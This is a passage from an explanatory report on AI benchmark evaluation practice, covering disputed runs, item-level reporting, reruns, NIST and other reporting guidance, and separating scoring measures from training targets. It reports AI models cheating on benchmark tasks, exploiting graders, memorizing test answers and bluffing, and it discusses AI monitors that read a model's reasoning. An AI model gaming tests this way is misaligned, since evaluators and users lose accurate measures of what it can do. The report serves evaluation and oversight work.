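If a rival scores 72% on all 500 tasks with no disputed runs, the order of the two models depends on how the first model's disputed runs are treated. If the rival instead scores 76%, it is ahead under all three treatments despite its lower headline score, so a reader can ignore the dispute when comparing the two.

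Evaluators have to find the disputed runs before they can do this. In late 2025, Hamin and Edelman, of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), described using an AI tool to search the center's old records. The search found successful cheating in at least 0.3% of runs on SWE-bench Verified and at least 4.8% on a set of computer security tasks. The treatment of those runs could hardly affect an average score on SWE-bench Verified, but it could reverse a close comparison on the security tasks. These rates predate GPT-5.6 Sol, whose time horizon depended mostly on how METR treated such runs.

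### Publishing the outcome of each task

Readers can reconcile the two quantities themselves if the evaluator publishes whether the model succeeded on each task and why each excluded task was left out. They can also apply the same exclusions to several models, which they can't do with averages.

Repeated runs give evaluators more information than a single accuracy figure. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out that two agents with the same accuracy can fail differently. One fails on the same tasks every time, so a user can learn to avoid them, while the other fails on different tasks in each run. The comment also reports that errors in the answer key distort measures of confidence more than measures of accuracy. If the key is wrong, an agent that solves a task and is rightly confident will look overconfident. Removing tasks with known grading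 errors from a customer service benchmark improved almost every agent's scores for predicting its own failures. Evaluators therefore need an accurate answer key to check calibration training.

Developers may train on whatever an evaluator publishes, so *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), recommends withholding part of a test. An evaluator can still publish each outcome under a task number and keep the question private. Readers could then recalculate the score, but they would have to trust the evaluator's reasons for excluding a task.

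### Running old models again

When only the grader changes, an evaluator can regrade saved answers. Epoch AI's February 2026 upgrade to version 2.0.0 changed how models produced their answers, so Epoch had to run models again. Epoch then made three smaller changes by early March and left the existing scores in place because it did not expect the changes to affect them.

Running the models again is expensive. Epoch allows a model up to 2 million tokens per task, not counting text it has already processed, so the limit for all 484 tasks is almost a billion tokens. Models rarely come close to that limit, but the cost helps explain why an evaluator might rerun only its key models. It must then drop the others from the comparison or use their old scores, which were measured under a lower token limit. It cannot safely adjust those scores by the average gain of the rerun models, because a higher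 limit probably helps some models more than others.

Some old models are no longer available, and *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* notes that companies update models without notice, so a second run under the same name may test a different model. An evaluator who cannot repeat the old test can at least mark the break in the series. I/B/E/S did not do this clearly enough, and researchers inferred a false trend.

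### Do excluded failures predict failures in use?

Accounting researchers judged exclusions by whether the excluded costs predicted later results. An AI evaluator could use the same kind of equation:

success in use = a + b₁ × success on included tasks + b₂ × success on excluded tasks

Excluding these tasks does no harm if b₂ is close to zero, but if b₂ is large, the headline result omits something that users will encounter.

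In the reconciliation, the model solved 20% of the 50 excluded tasks and 76% of the others without breaking the rules. Suppose the developer excluded those tasks because they need network access, which its test machines block. If the model solves 75% of such tasks when customers use it, the test machines caused the low score and the exclusion was sensible, but if it still solves only 20%, the exclusion hid a weakness in the model.

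Few evaluators can run this test yet, because it needs records of how models perform after release. A report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026), based on three workshops and a review of research on such monitoring, records repeated calls for guidance on field studies and incident tracking. Doyle and colleagues had data on more than 140,000 company quarters, but an evaluator may have only a few dozen models. An evaluator with so few would do better to compare kinds of task within a model. Customers also stop giving a model tasks it handles badly, so an important weakness can look rare in the records.

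### What reporting standards ask for

CAISI, part of NIST, released a draft guide to benchmark testing, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026. The draft covers how to choose a benchmark, run it and report the results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* calls the practices preliminary and their adoption voluntary. NIST took comments until March 31, and its list of updates showed no final version by early December. The Network's guide, completed in July, builds on the draft and addresses independent evaluators.

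| Choice | What current guidance recommends |
|---|---|
| Score under both rules | Choose measures that fit the purpose; the Network's guide does not mention the training rule |
| Fix exclusions in advance | The Network calls preregistration best practice |
| Publish item-level outcomes | The NIST draft suggests considering it; the Network advises keeping full records |
| Show each treatment of disputed runs | The Network advises looking for cheating but gives no rule for scoring it |
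| Run old models again | The Network advises labelling versions, and considering a rerun after finding a fault |
| Compare excluded failures with use | The Network advises considering whether a test should predict a real outcome |

None of these recommendations has the force of Regulation G, and even the firmer ones leave gaps. The Network's guide does not cover how to interpret results, and it leaves much of the detail on testing agents to other documents, although disputed runs arise most often with agents. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) objects that the draft treats an evaluation as a single event and does not discuss when to repeat it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further in that, according to the Network, it requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible, but this general standard does not prescribe a reconciliation.

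NIST is extending its guidance to uplift tests, which measure how much AI improves what people can do. Its draft *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), published on November 24, is open for comment until February 22, 2027.

### When to keep a measure different

There is a serious objection to matching the training target to the recorded measure. A developer can more easily train to the test, raising the score without improving the quality it is supposed to represent. The two quantities would then agree perfectly, so comparing them would not reveal the problem.

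Suppose training raises a model's score on the developer's own tests from 60% to 80%. An evaluator using the same tests will also record a 20-point gain. If the evaluator instead uses private tests of equal difficulty and records a rise from 60% to 68%, 12 of the 20 points did not carry over. The model may have gained those points by memorizing answers or exploiting the developer's grader, but the gap could also have a harmless cause, such as a private grader that rejects the format the model learned. The evaluator can rule out the harmless explanation by applying the developer's definition of success to new questions, so in this case it makes sense to align the scoring rules and keep the questions separate.

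ISED recommends comparing scores on public and withheld questions in this way. It warns that withholding a few questions isn't enough, because developers can use the public ones to generate similar training material. NIST has started a program on the same principle. In July, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reported that the program would grade models with data available nowhere else. It would begin with models that interpret images as well as text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

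Testing a model on new questions cannot reveal a fault in the scoring rule. If a developer rewards accuracy and gives no credit for abstaining, a private test scored by accuracy will reward bluffing too. OpenAI's user trial of the GPT-4o update had this weakness. To detect such a fault, developers need a measure that is defined differently and is closer to what people want, such as a test of sycophancy or a maintainer's judgement of code. A low score on that measure may show that the developer taught the wrong thing, but it does not show that the model failed to learn what it was taught.

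A model's written reasoning can serve as a separate measure if the developer does not reward or punish its content. Barak and colleagues compared how well an AI monitor found problems in a model's behaviour using this reasoning and using the model's confessions. Confessions helped in some cases, but in many tests the monitor did worse with them than with the reasoning. Some of those tests measured the influence of a hint or bias, which a confession of wrongdoing may not mention. The reasoning can also reveal problems that nobody anticipated, because it is not limited, as a confession is, to what the developer thought to ask about.

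Which measure to use depends on what the evaluator wants to find out:

| Question | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| Did the model learn what its developer rewarded? | The training rule, with new questions |
| Can the model adapt to a stated cost of errors? | An open rubric with several penalties |
| Did the model memorize the test? | The same rule, with public and private questions |
| Did the developer reward the right thing? | A different rule, kept out of training |
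| Should a customer use the model? | The customer's own tasks and cost of errors |

If a separate measure uses private questions, outsiders cannot check them for faults. OpenAI found the broken tasks in two public coding benchmarks only by examining the tasks closely. An evaluator can make faults easier to find by letting an independent reviewer inspect the private questions. It can also publish the scoring rule, so that nobody mistakes a difference in definition for dishonesty or a lack of skill.

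Developers must also avoid basing decisions on the evaluator's measure. If a developer submits ten versions of a model to a private test and releases the one with the highest score, the test becomes part of the training target, even though no version was trained on the questions. An evaluator can limit the number of submissions, publish every result, and replace the questions after developers have had many chances to select models by score.
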